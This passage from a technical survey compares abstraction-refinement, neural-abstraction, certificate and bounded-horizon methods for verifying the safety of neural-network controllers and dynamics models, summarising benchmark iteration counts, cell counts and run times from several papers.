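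Even a complete list of the regions would not give the right set of cells, because region boundaries mark where the network's formula changes, while safety depends on which states lead to the bad set. For each region, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching* computes the states that move into a given set by taking the set's preimage under the region's affine formula and intersecting it with the region. The resulting boundary can cut through a region anywhere. For example, the neuron ReLU(2x − 1) changes its formula at 0.5, but the boundary between safe and dangerous states in the earlier example is at 1. A single box can also be enough to prove safety, even if it contains thousands of regions.

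### Refining only where it matters

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a trade-off in current methods, which build either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. Local refinement is meant to keep the abstraction small by leaving most cells coarse.

*Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (Meyer and Dimarogonas, 2017) uses refinement to design a controller rather than to verify an existing one. In its example, the temperatures in an eight-room building must pass through a prescribed sequence of cells within two hours. Dividing each room's temperature range into five intervals gives 5⁸ = 390,625 initial cells. The method works backward from the last cell in the sequence and splits a cell only if it finds no control setting that leads from that cell to the next one. It also divides the building into five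 overlapping subsystems of two rooms each, and handles each subsystem on the assumption that the others reach their own targets.

The table shows how many reachable sets each approach has to compute, at the finest resolution that the method needed.

| Approach | One model of all eight rooms | Five models of two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 6.55 × 10²⁰ | 544,000 |
| Local refinement | at most 6.74 × 10¹⁵ | 9,933 |

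The largest number is 80⁸ cells times 5⁸ control settings. Local refinement alone reduces it by a factor of about 100,000. Dividing the building reduces it even more, because it lowers the cell exponent from eight to two. Using both methods together took 36 seconds, while local refinement of the undivided model had not finished after 64 hours.

However, each subsystem has less information, so it may need finer cells, and the method can fail even if a suitable controller exists. Meyer and Dimarogonas recommend the method for large systems whose parts influence each other only weakly. A dense neural network mixes all coordinates in every layer, so it may not have such parts.

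### Replacing the grid with a small network

*Neural Abstractions* sets the boundaries between regions by training a network N. If N approximates the true velocity f with a certified error of at most ε, then dx/dt = N(x) + d, where d is any disturbance of size at most ε, includes every behaviour of the original system. Each linear region of N becomes one location of a hybrid automaton with affine dynamics. H hidden neurons have 2ᴴ possible on-off patterns, but the tool builds these patterns one neuron at a time and drops a partial pattern as soon as its region is empty.

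The paper compares these networks with a mesh of equal-sized triangles or tetrahedra. The figures for the networks are averages over successful runs.

| System | Mesh pieces | Mesh error bound | Network pieces | Network error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine, 2 variables | 8 | 1.33 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Jet engine, 2 variables | 128 | 0.083 | 61 | 0.058 |
| Steam governor, 3 variables | 24 | 3.58 | 27 | 0.27 |
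| Steam governor, 3 variables | 192 | 0.89 | 236 | 0.18 |

Halving the mesh width divides its error bound by 4 and multiplies the number of pieces by 2ⁿ. At this rate, the mesh for the steam governor would need about 2,100 pieces to reach an error bound of 0.18, roughly nine times as many as the network. Part of the difference may come from how the errors were calculated, since the mesh bound uses a general formula based on second derivatives, while the solver checks each network directly against the true dynamics.

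Certification is slow. For the jet engine, it took 194 of the 215 seconds needed for the whole safety proof. Training can also fail. On one system, half of the runs with ten neurons did not reach an error of 0.5 within 300 seconds.

A small network also does not remove the factor Lᵀ. In discrete time, a step of the abstraction can differ from the true step by up to 2ε, and each later step can multiply this difference by up to L. With L = 1.5 and ten steps, guaranteeing a final error of at most 0.05 requires an ε of about 0.0002.

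Fewer pieces do not always make the analysis faster. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, compared three kinds of network on the same two-dimensional system:

| Dynamics within a piece | Average number of pieces | Average error bound | Average time to compute reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 73.4 | 1.97 | 16 s |
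| Affine | 23.8 | 0.12 | 4.4 s |
| Smooth and nonlinear | 1 | 0.08 | 266 s |

The smooth network needs no partition, but its reachable sets took the longest to compute. The affine version was the fastest here, even though constant dynamics are simpler, because its smaller error kept the reachable sets tighter.

Edwards and colleagues also applied the method to a neural differential equation with three hidden layers. They replaced it with a network of five ReLU neurons, which had four to seven affine pieces and an error bound of 0.2. The proof has to tolerate a disturbance of that size throughout the run. Training, certification and analysis together took about 18 seconds, compared with 205 seconds for a direct analysis of the original.

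### Certifying the approximation in parallel

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the certification step. The tool divides the domain into boxes and replaces the true dynamics in each box with a linear formula plus a bounded remainder. A neural network verifier can then check the box without nonlinear arithmetic. If the verifier finds a possible violation, the tool evaluates the true dynamics at that point. It stops checking the box if the violation is real and halves the box along one coordinate if it is spurious. The boxes are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

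This loop also refines on counterexamples, but its task is easier than a safety proof because it compares two functions over a single step. For smooth dynamics, the remainder shrinks as the boxes get smaller. If the true error is below ε by some fixed margin everywhere, small enough boxes will pass the check. If the largest error is exactly ε, the tool may keep splitting the boxes around that point forever.

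The method certified a seven-variable spacecraft model in 95 seconds, while the solver that *Neural Abstractions* relies on timed out after an hour. It needs fewer splits because it treats each output separately and divides only the coordinates that matter for that output. In the jet engine model, for example, one of the two equations is linear, so it needs only one box.

Exponential growth remains possible when the functions are complicated everywhere. In another test, the tool compared a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on the three-variable Lorenz system, with a version 98.4% smaller. It processed 3,504,327 boxes in 89 hours to certify an error of 0.6. This shows that the two networks give similar outputs, but does not prove either one safe. A safety proof would still require analyzing the smaller network, which has 640 hidden neurons, over many steps.

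The tool can also certify part of a domain. For a network that predicts 50 future states, it certified an error of at most 0.1 on 99.03% of the domain and found 29 counterexamples elsewhere. A safety proof could use this result only if it also showed that no run starts in the remaining 0.97%, or if it allowed for larger errors there.

### Proofs without a finite model

A certificate is a function whose properties prove the specification directly, so no one has to build a finite model. For safety, the function B could satisfy three conditions:

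- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 for every bad state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 at the next state.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant, so a certificate is a proof with two cells, defined by a formula. For ReLU(2x − 1), with initial states from 0.5 to 0.9 and bad states from 2 upward, B(x) = x − 1 is enough. The size of the proof depends on the formula for B rather than on the number of cells in a grid. The difficulty is now in finding B, as Abate explains.

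The search usually works like the one for bisimulation quotients. A learner proposes a candidate for B, often a neural network, and a verifier returns any state that violates the conditions as a new sample.

This search can also run forever even though every counterexample rules out the current candidate. Suppose the learner for ReLU(2x − 1) only considers functions of the form B(x) = x − c, where every c from 0.9 to 1 is valid. The learner starts with c = 1.9, and the verifier returns a state just above 1.45, which satisfies x ≤ 1.9 but moves to a state above 1.9. If the learner lowers c only as far as each counterexample requires, its next candidates are 1.45, 1.225, 1.1125 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. A learner that always tries the midpoint between 0.9 and its last failed candidate would move from 1.9 to 1.4, 1.15, 1.025 and then 0.9625, which is valid.

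The form of B may also be too restrictive, as polyhedra were for the system on the parabola. Even if a suitable function exists, training may not find it, and the verifier may time out on a correct candidate. Abate notes that researchers have produced many sufficient proof rules, while the question of when a certificate must exist is newer and less explored. He also describes work that replaces the exact verifier with statistical guarantees from samples, which scales better but gives a result that holds only with high probability.

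A counterexample in this search is a state where one candidate fails, not a run that reaches the bad set. So failed candidates do not show that the system is unsafe, however many there are. If it is unsafe, no certificate exists, and the search can go on forever unless a separate program looks for an unsafe run.

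## Measured loop lengths and state counts, compared with software

In the most detailed measurements on neural policies, slow iterations were a bigger obstacle than the number of iterations. Vinzent and colleagues proved 14 policies safe in 9 to 72 iterations each, with average iteration times ranging from under a second to 42 minutes. Seven more runs reached the 12-hour limit without a verdict, each after at most 36 iterations.

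The table below also includes experiments that use refinement for other purposes. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) refines cells to choose control actions under random noise, so its loop designs a controller instead of checking one. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) retrains the network in every round. The systems from Clarke and colleagues contain no network, and Peper and colleagues use a network in only one of their three examples. Network sizes give the number of hidden layers and the neurons in each. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

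| Source | System | State variables | Network | Iterations | Final size | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinzent and colleagues, 2023 | 4 blocks | integers | 2 × 16 | 10 | 19 predicates | 9 s | safe |
| | 6 blocks | integers | 2 × 16 | 23 | 40 predicates | 255 s | safe |
| | 8 blocks | integers | 2 × 16 | 32 | 64 predicates | 8.1 h | safe |
| | 8 blocks | integers | 2 × 64 | 5 | 14 predicates | 12 h | no verdict |
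| | 4 blocks with costs | integers | 2 × 64 | 10 | 29 predicates | 7.0 h | safe |
| | 8-puzzle | integers | 2 × 32 | 72 | 123 predicates | 11.1 h | safe |
| | 8-puzzle | integers | 2 × 64 | 66 | 128 predicates | 11.7 h | safe |
| | 8-puzzle with costs | integers | 2 × 16 | 30 | 87 predicates | 2.2 h | unsafe |
| | Transport | integers | 2 × 32 | 22 | 39 predicates | 64 s | unsafe |
| Vinzent and colleagues, 2026 | 4 blocks | integers | 2 × 64 | – | – | 2.1 h | risk between 0.17 and 0.19 |
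| Jin and colleagues | Mountain car | 2 | 2 × 16 | – | – | 333 s per round | verified after retraining |
| | Cart and pole | 4 | 3 × 64 | – | – | 57 min per round | verified after retraining |
| Adams and colleagues | Nonlinear system | 2 | 3 × 20 | – | 1,500 cells | 65 s | controller with probability bounds |
| | Car | 3 | 4 × 50 | – | 10,000 cells | 36 min | controller with probability bounds |
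| | Nonlinear system | 5 | 5 × 100 | – | 15,000 cells | 2 h | controller with probability bounds |
| Peper and colleagues | Mountain car | 2 | – | – | 6,500 cells | 77 min | 43% of good cells certified |
| | Unicycle | 3 | none | – | 15,000 cells | 34 min | 4.5% of good cells certified |
| Clarke and colleagues | Car steering | 3 | none | 3 | 12 cells | 69 s | safe |
| | Cruise control | 3 | none | 46 | 29 cells | 495 s | safe |
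| | Cruise control, short fragments | 3 | none | 10 | 15 cells | 43 s | safe |

### Neural policies with integer states

Vinzent and colleagues tested their loop on 27 policies from three planning problems. In Blocksworld, the policy moves blocks between stacks, and a state is bad if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles, and certain tile positions are bad. In Transport, a truck has to deliver packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Every policy is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The researchers left out a fourth problem, a racetrack, because a tool can search all of its states one by one.

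Moves in Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle can fail, and each failure raises the cost of moving the same block or tile again. Half of the policies for these two problems take the costs into account.

The loop proved 14 policies safe and found a real violation in 6. The other 7 runs reached the time limit, although the loop must eventually stop on a finite state space. The loop reached a verdict on all 9 policies with 16 neurons per layer, 6 of 9 with 32, and 5 of 9 with 64.

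In Blocksworld with the smallest networks, going from 4 to 6 to 8 blocks increased the number of iterations from 10 to 23 to 32, and the average time per iteration from 0.9 seconds to 11 seconds to 15 minutes. From 4 to 8 blocks, the number of iterations roughly tripled, while the average time per iteration grew about a thousandfold.

For the 4-block policies that consider costs, larger networks also increased the total time but not the number of iterations. The loop took 11 iterations and 6 minutes with 16 neurons per layer, 11 iterations and 10 minutes with 32, and 10 iterations and 7 hours with 64.

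Checking whether one cell has a transition to another is slow because each ReLU adds a case to consider. Smaller cells leave fewer neurons undecided, but having many of them requires many more checks. In earlier experiments with hand-picked predicates, run time was lowest for a medium number of predicates and rose steeply on either side. A run can therefore stall early, while its cells are still large. With a 64-neuron-per-layer policy for 8 blocks, one run completed only 4 iterations in 12 hours.

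The seven unfinished runs are weak evidence of divergence because they had reached between 14 and 86 predicates, and some successful proofs needed more than 120. The range of 9 to 72 iterations also depends on the time limit. Both 8-puzzle proofs took more than 11 hours, so with an 11-hour limit the longest successful proof would have had 32 iterations instead of 72.

Across all 14 proofs, 81 of the 329 iterations fixed false alarms caused by a wrong assumption about which action the network would output. Most of the others removed paths that were impossible under any policy.

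In Transport the proportions were reversed, and 25 of the 29 iterations concerned the network. One of these policies can reach a bad state in a single step, but the loop took 22 iterations to confirm it. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that most of those iterations were spent looking for the right starting state, since the loop tests only one candidate run per iteration.

Implementation choices also had a large effect. The version in the table, which separates the tested state from the witness, reached 20 verdicts. The version that separates the tested state from every other state reached 17, although it was often faster on easy problems.

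Search order mattered even more. The tool first explores the abstract states that agree with the bad states on the most predicates. Without this rule, it reached only 13 verdicts and took 8 hours to find one violation that it had found in under 3 minutes with it.

Individual run times are only a rough guide. Reusing transitions from the previous abstraction usually saved a little time, but the proof for 8 blocks took 8.1 hours with reuse and 5.6 hours without it.

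### Measuring a risk instead of reaching a verdict

The 2026 paper by Vinzent and colleagues replaces the yes-or-no question with a probability. Its loop computes a lower and an upper bound on the chance that the policy reaches a bad state, assuming the worst about everything that is not random. The loop stops when the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

Half of the runs on 32 policies finished within the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB, and 10 of these found a risk of at least 0.95. These results are consistent with the earlier safety proofs because the new benchmarks add accidents, such as a block falling onto the table by chance in Blocksworld. Of the 16 unfinished runs, 10 had only established that the risk was between 0.1 and 1, and another five had narrowed it to a range narrower than 0.3.

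The paper gives times and bounds but no iteration counts. It identifies a bottleneck that the simpler loop lacks. In this loop, a counterexample is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the allowed risk, and the loop may need a great many unlikely paths to exceed that limit. In eight runs the set grew beyond 10,000 paths, and six of those runs did not finish.

Such sets can become more common with a small change to the policy that makes training easier, which is to let it choose only among actions that are possible in the current state. Of the 13 runs on policies with this filter, 9 failed to finish, compared with 7 of the 19 without it. The loop has a termination theorem here as well, but it gives no useful limit on how long a single counterexample takes to analyze.

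### Retraining the network in every round

Trainify, the tool by Jin and colleagues, makes the network easier to verify by giving it the lower and upper bounds of the cell that contains the state, instead of the exact state. The network therefore outputs the same action everywhere in the cell, and the tool can compute transitions from the plant's equations alone.

Each round trains the network, builds the abstraction and checks the property. If the check fails, the tool splits the cells where the failure occurred, using only the coordinates that appear in the property, and trains again. It does not check whether the counterexample was real. Jin and colleagues accept that this causes more rounds, but argue that the extra training also improves the controller.

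Trainify verified all 16 test cases, which covered six control problems with different networks and properties. In one problem, mountain car, a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Increasing the two hidden layers from 16 to 200 neurons for this problem raised the verification time only from 27 to 29 seconds per round. Verisig 2.0, which analyzes the network directly, took 46 seconds on a conventionally trained network of the smaller size and over an hour on one of the larger size.

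Verification could still be slow for difficult plants. For the cart-pole system, it took 54 minutes per round, while training took about 2 minutes.

The paper reports average times per round but neither the number of rounds nor the number of cells. Even with those numbers, the comparison with a normal refinement loop would be only approximate. Retraining changes the system, so an alarm that one round removes can come back in the next, and the progress guarantee, which assumes a fixed system, does not apply. Also, a successful run shows that the tool found some network it could verify, whereas Vinzent and colleagues had to work with the network they were given.

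### Neural dynamics models with real-valued states

The systems that Adams and colleagues study are the closest to those in the earlier sections, because their networks compute the next state themselves. At each step the controller selects one of several networks, and the system adds Gaussian noise to that network's output. In two of the examples the system must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and in the third it must reach two goals.

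When the model includes Gaussian noise, every cell can reach every other with some small probability, because the disturbance can be arbitrarily large. The abstraction therefore stores a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition. The loop scores each cell based on how uncertain its transition probabilities are, because there is no single spurious path to remove. In each round, it splits a fixed number of the highest-scoring cells, each along the direction in which the network stretches it most.

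For the three-dimensional car, this produced about 10,000 cells. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest of these cells would have had about 50,000. Most of the small cells were in critical places, such as the corners of the obstacle.

The five-dimensional example ended with about 15,000 cells, fewer than the 16,807 in a uniform grid with seven intervals per coordinate. That makes about 225 million pairs of cells for each of the three actions, and building the abstractions took 1.5 of the 2 hours. The result was still informative for a large part of the state space. However, these numbers do not predict how many cells a safety proof for a fixed, noise-free network would need, because the example included noise and had a different goal.

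Peper and colleagues found in their experiments that refinement did worse than a finer grid. They measured the share of good starting cells that each abstraction could certify, where a cell is good if every run from it satisfies the property. For the mountain car with a neural controller, the refinement loop increased the number of cells from 400 to about 6,500. With box-shaped enclosures, the certified share rose from 8% to 43%, and construction took 77 minutes.

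The same paper tests a uniform grid of 10,000 cells for this car, which took 0.2 seconds to build and certified 84% of its cells. The loop took about 26,000 times as long and produced a less useful abstraction. The comparison is not quite fair, because the grid has about 50% more cells and the measure counts cells rather than area, so splitting a cell gives that region more weight.

For a unicycle with a conventional controller, the loop nearly doubled the number of cells, from 8,000 to 15,000, but the certified share fell from 9% to 4.5% with boxes and stayed at 9% with polytopes. A uniform grid of 216,000 cells took 9 seconds to build and certified 22%.

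Part of the reason is that the property requires both vehicles to eventually reach a goal, so an abstract run that stays in one cell forever is a counterexample. Splitting the cell often leaves smaller cells with the same problem. Peper and colleagues had more success by proving that every run leaves a cell within a certain number of steps and then deleting the cell's transition to itself. This raised the certified share from 20% to 40% on the large unicycle grid with polytopes. A loop that checks only safety does not have this problem, because staying in a harmless cell forever is safe.

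### Hybrid systems without a network

In their first example, Clarke and colleagues ask whether a car driving along a road can end up in the canal beside it. The car's state consists of its position across the road, its heading and a timer. When the car reaches the edge, the controller steers it back and then straightens it out, using the timer to set how long it turns.

The initial abstraction has eight cells, one for each of the seven driving modes and one for the starting states. Model checking returns three counterexamples in turn:

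1. The car drifts over the left edge and straight into the canal.
2. It reaches the right edge, overcorrects, crosses the road and enters the canal on the left.
3. It reaches the left edge, overcorrects to the right edge, overcorrects again and then enters the canal.

The loop refutes all three and splits four cells along the way, so the final abstraction has 12.

The loop's running time depends on how it computes successors. Using only the tight polyhedral method took 185 seconds. Trying the coarse method first reduced tight computations from five to three and the time to 69 seconds. A further version first tries to refute a fragment of the path one or two transitions long, which avoids some unnecessary splits and therefore some new counterexamples. This version needed two counterexamples, one tight computation and 20 seconds.

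The cruise-control example has four gears and two driving modes, and the bad state is a collision with the car ahead. With complete counterexamples, the loop went through 46 and ended with 29 cells after 495 seconds. With short fragments, it went through 10 and ended with 15 cells after 43 seconds. Five of those 10 could be refuted from a single transition. For instance, a car in first gear that is already keeping its distance cannot hit the car ahead.

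CheckMate, an existing tool for such systems, needed 728 seconds for the same proof. These times come from a 1.4 GHz Pentium 4, so only their ratios are still useful.

Both versions of the loop verified the same property of the same system, but one took almost five times as many iterations. The iteration count therefore depends on the loop as well as the system, and a high count alone does not show that a system is hard to verify.

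Some of the difference in the final number of cells existed before refinement began, because Clarke and colleagues start with one cell per driving mode, while Peper and colleagues start with hundreds or thousands.

### General-purpose model checkers on neural policies

One way to test whether neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary programs is to run a tool on them that was not designed for networks. Vinzent and colleagues did this with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. They translated each policy into nuXmv's input language and tried six of its methods, two of which refine predicate abstractions.

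None of the methods proved any policy safe within 12 hours, although five of the six can prove safety in principle. One of the two predicate-refinement methods found a single violation, and the other never finished.

nuXmv was competitive at finding violations. On three of the six unsafe policies, its best method was roughly 10 to 20 times faster than the specialized loop. These methods search for short runs into the bad set, and every known violation was at most four steps long. On the Transport policies, the specialized loop was 11 to 190 times faster.

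The probabilistic experiments had a similar outcome. Vinzent and colleagues tried five established probabilistic model checkers on the 32 policies. Storm solved one instance, and the other four solved none. Some of these tools do not support real-valued variables, so the translation had to round the network's values.

This comparison runs different tools on the same systems, so it is more informative than comparing loop lengths from unrelated papers. It still does not isolate the effect of the refinement method, because the specialized tool also uses a solver for neural networks and its own search order, and the translation may have been a poor fit for the general-purpose tools. The result does show that a standard refinement loop is not enough if its solver handles neural networks badly.

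### Comparing the figures with software

SLAM, Microsoft's tool for checking Windows device drivers, uses the same kind of loop as Blast. Blast verified 8 of Jhala and McMillan's 13 programs with one predicate language and 12 with another. Vinzent and colleagues' loop returned a verdict on 20 of 27 policies.

These success rates don't show which problem is easier. Jhala and McMillan wrote their programs to make refinement difficult, while the policies come from existing planning benchmarks. The rates also depend on the time limits. SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, has for years given each tool 15 minutes of processor time per task. With 15 minutes instead of 12 hours, the loop would have reached 12 verdicts on the policies and finished only 7 of its 14 safety proofs.

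Loop lengths are even harder to compare than success rates because an iteration can mean one path, one fragment of a path or a complete retraining, depending on the paper. Some methods also have two loops. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes an inner loop that adds counterexamples to a set of samples and an outer loop that refines the grid when learning fails. The outer loop typically runs less often, so the reported length depends on which loop one counts.

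The number of cells depends on how the predicates are spread over the variables as well as on how many predicates there are. Forty bounds spread evenly over two variables make 21² = 441 cells, but over eight variables they make 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. In the 14 safety proofs, the loop added about two predicates per iteration, each of which could divide many cells, whereas a split in the loop of Clarke and colleagues adds exactly one cell.

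Software tools also benefit from the structure of the program. An abstract state in SLAM or Blast includes the current line, and Blast can use different predicates at different lines. A large program may have many predicates in total but only a few at each line. An iterated network has no program lines. A tool could instead keep separate predicates for different regions of the state space, but it would first have to find suitable regions.

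Published experiments probably give too favorable a picture of both fields, since researchers tend to choose examples that their tools can handle. Vinzent and colleagues list their unfinished runs, which makes their results more useful than a collection of successes. Clarke and colleagues report only two systems and verified both, so their results show that a loop can succeed, but not how often it does.

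A program contains conditions such as x = 0 or i < n, which often make good predicates. The planning problems contain similar conditions, since a move is possible only if certain inequalities hold, and the loop can take its predicates from these inequalities. About three quarters of the iterations in the safety proofs did not concern the network, so these proofs resemble software verification.

When the network caused a false alarm, the loop had no comparable information and could use only bounds on single variables.

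Longer loops are the least supported of the apparent differences between neural systems and software. The policies needed dozens of iterations, and a better choice of path fragments changed the number of iterations by a factor of almost five even without a network. The measured state counts don't support a general claim either, because they depend so much on the initial grid and the property.

The computation needed to reason about a single step is a more robust difference. It rose sharply with network size while the number of iterations stayed the same, and it fell to almost nothing in Trainify, where the verifier did not have to analyze the network.

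Ready-made predicates are also still lacking, and this should matter more for networks that compute all of the dynamics. Such a system has no rules for moves and no driving modes, so a tool can directly read off only the conditions that define the initial and bad sets. The range of 9 to 72 iterations comes from systems with many more conditions to read off, and it may well be too low for a neural dynamics model of similar size.

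## Stopping at a bounded horizon

A limit on the number of steps makes reachability decidable for ReLU maps with polyhedral initial and bad sets. The undecidability proof depends on runs of unlimited length, since no one can compute in advance how long a counter machine will run. With a horizon of T steps, a tool checks only steps 0 to T, and each check is a finite computation.

The limit also stops some loops that would otherwise run forever. On the tent map, for example, the backward loop finishes after 20 rounds if it ignores counterexamples longer than 20 steps.

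### Unrolling the network

To check step t, a tool can join t copies of the network end to end and determine whether this deeper network maps some initial state into the bad set. It must repeat this check for every step, because a run can enter the bad set and leave it before step T.

Each query is an instance of an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. The known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

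Guy Katz and colleagues first stated this result for ReLU networks, with the offending input as the certificate. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange object that a real number can have infinitely many digits, so this certificate might not be short. They instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, since linear programming can check a given pattern in polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* later proves that if an offending input exists, a short one does too, so the original certificate also works.

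Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard by turning a logical formula into a network with one input per variable. Two ReLUs compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The query requires this value to be 0, so each input must be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The rest of the network checks the formula.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, but unrolling adds another copy of the network at every step. A network with 64 ReLUs has 1,280 after 20 steps, which allows about 2 × 10³⁸⁵ on-off patterns. Solvers avoid checking most of them, because many patterns are impossible and a ReLU whose input never changes sign doesn't need to be split into cases. Other tools split the initial region into smaller pieces until their bounds are tight enough. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that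 this can take exponentially many verification calls.

*On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) proves that reachability within T steps is NP-complete even for continuous piecewise-affine maps on a square, which have only two state variables. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. One coordinate stores a list of yes-or-no choices as digits, one for each number. Each step reads one digit and either adds the corresponding number to a total in the other coordinate or skips it. The initial set contains every possible list, so some run reaches the target if and only if some of the numbers add up to it.

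### Time limits and mode switches

A ten-second limit does not make exact computation finite for a neural differential equation in the same way. Even in the affine case, the solution of dx/dt = Ax is exp(At)·x₀, and Frehse, Giacobbe and Henzinger note in *Space-time Interpolants* that a computer can calculate the matrix exp(At) to any finite accuracy but not exactly. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025) explain in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* that encoding affine hybrid systems exactly produces formulas with transcendental functions, for which satisfiability is undecidable.

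Tools therefore compute enclosures, which can prove safety up to the time limit but cannot confirm a violation. If a run only touches the boundary of the bad set, a tool may be unable to determine whether the system is safe, however accurate the enclosures are.

A time limit also does not limit the number of mode switches. A hybrid automaton can switch after half a second, then after another quarter, then an eighth, and so on, making infinitely many switches within one second. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) proves that time-bounded reachability is undecidable for rectangular automata whose variables can both rise and fall. The proof simulates entire runs of a two-counter machine within a bounded time.

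The problem is decidable if no variable can fall. Suppose three variables rise at a rate of at most 2, and some switches require a variable to equal 1 and then reset it to 0. Each variable needs at least half a time unit to return to 1, so at most 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 such switches can occur in 10 time units. The number of other switches has no limit, but Brihaye and colleagues show that a run with a bounded number of switches can always replace a longer one. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proves that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which makes it harder than any problem in NP. The result does not cover the usual box enclosures of neural differential equations, because their variables rise in some boxes and fall in others.

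A neural controller that acts at fixed intervals is easier to analyze over a bounded horizon because it makes a finite number of decisions. If it acts every 0.1 seconds, it makes 100 decisions in ten seconds, although the plant's motion between decisions may still be impossible to compute exactly.

### Limiting both time and switches

Kundu and colleagues apply a refinement loop to several hybrid automata running in parallel. The loop is limited to runs with at most k switches and a bounded time in each location. A logic solver first finds a path to the unsafe location in the graph of locations, ignoring the continuous dynamics. The loop then computes an enclosure of the states that can follow this path. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the loop excludes the path and searches for another.

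Only finitely many paths have at most k switches, so the loop always stops. It returns only "safe" or "unknown" because it works with enclosures.

One benchmark has two objects moving on a 25-by-25 grid, which gives 390,625 combined locations. The new tool took 4.6 seconds on a safe instance with a limit of 4 switches and 299 seconds on another with a limit of 8. Of the four competing tools, only the established SpaceEx solved either instance within the time and memory limits, taking 304 seconds for the first. The new tool loses its advantage when there are few locations. On an oscillator with 66 variables and four locations, it took 23 seconds and SpaceEx took 3. An iterated network has no ready-made locations, so it resembles the oscillator more than the grid.

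The grid experiments limited each stay in a location to 20 time units. A proof for up to 8 switches therefore covers at most nine stays of 20 units each, and it does not cover a run that spends 21 units in its first location. The paper's formal definition of bounded safety limits only the number of switches, so readers need the experimental settings to know what a "safe" verdict covers.

### An adjustable bounded check for recurrent networks

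*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* represents reachable sets as hybrid zonotopes, which are sets defined by linear equations over continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables equal to −1 or 1. Each unstable ReLU adds one binary variable if represented exactly.

The user limits how many unstable ReLUs the tool keeps exact. Relaxing a ReLU whose input ranges from α < 0 to β > 0 replaces its graph with a triangle of area −αβ/2. This area is 1.5 for inputs from −1 to 3 and 0.15 for inputs from −0.1 to 3. The tool keeps the ReLUs with the largest triangles exact and relaxes the others. Raising the limit never makes the computed sets larger, and once it covers all unstable ReLUs, the sets are exact.

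The system is safe up to the horizon if none of these sets intersects the bad set. When the sets are exact, any intersection proves a violation. The tool can also work backward from the bad set and intersect the result with the initial set to find which initial states lead to a violation.

The paper's main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with one recurrent network modeling the carts and another controlling them. The horizon of T = 5 covers four transitions, or 0.4 seconds of motion, because the initial state counts as step 1. Computing those transitions involves 48 hidden units, but only 9 ReLUs are unstable. An exact description therefore has at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations of binary values, and allowing at most two exact ReLUs reduces that maximum to four.

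### What a bounded verdict means

"Safe for T steps" means that no run from the initial set is in the bad set at any step from 0 to T. It does not guarantee safety at step T + 1. For example, the network ReLU(x + 1), with initial states from 0 to 0.5 and bad states from 21 upward, is safe for 20 steps because the largest state reachable by then is 20.5. At step 21, every run is in the bad set. Starting the bad set at T + 1 gives a similar example for any T.

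The danger is easy to foresee here, but a run can also look settled for much of the horizon. Under ReLU(2x), a run that starts at 0.001 has only reached 0.032 after five steps. It reaches 0.512 after nine steps and passes 1 on the tenth.

### k-induction

A bounded check can still be part of a proof for unlimited time. The method of k-induction combines two checks:

1. No run from the initial set is in the bad set at steps 0 to k − 1.
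2. No sequence of k consecutive good states, starting anywhere in the state space, leads directly to a bad state.

The first check ensures that any run reaching the bad set would have at least k good states before its first bad one. The second check rules out such a run, so no run reaches the bad set.

An example is the network 1 + 4·ReLU(1 − x) on the non-negative numbers, with initial states from 0.8 to 1 and bad states from 3 upward. For k = 1, the second check fails because the good state 0.4 moves to 3.4. For k = 2, it succeeds because only states up to 0.5 move into the bad set, and no state moves to 0.5 or below, since the network's output is always at least 1. The first check also succeeds, since the initial states are at most 1 and their successors at most 1.8. The two checks for k = 2 therefore prove safety for all time.

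If the second check fails on a sequence that starts outside the initial set, the result is inconclusive and the tool has to increase k, possibly forever. Under ReLU(2x − 1), with bad states from 2 upward, the second check fails for every k, for the same reason that the backward loop diverged on this system. Given the invariant x ≤ 1, the tool can ignore the states above 1, and k = 1 is enough.

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) added k-induction and a partly automated search for invariants to whiRL, a verifier for neural policies. The first version checked only a limited number of steps, so it could find violations but could prove important properties only under strong assumptions, such as that every run ends after very few steps. The new version proved properties of neural controllers for internet traffic, video streaming and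 computing resources that the first version could not prove.

The cost depends on k instead of the length of the run. For properties of the network's output, *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) unrolls the network k times for the first check and k + 1 times for the second. The second check can also be harder because its sequences may start anywhere, which usually leaves more ReLUs unstable.

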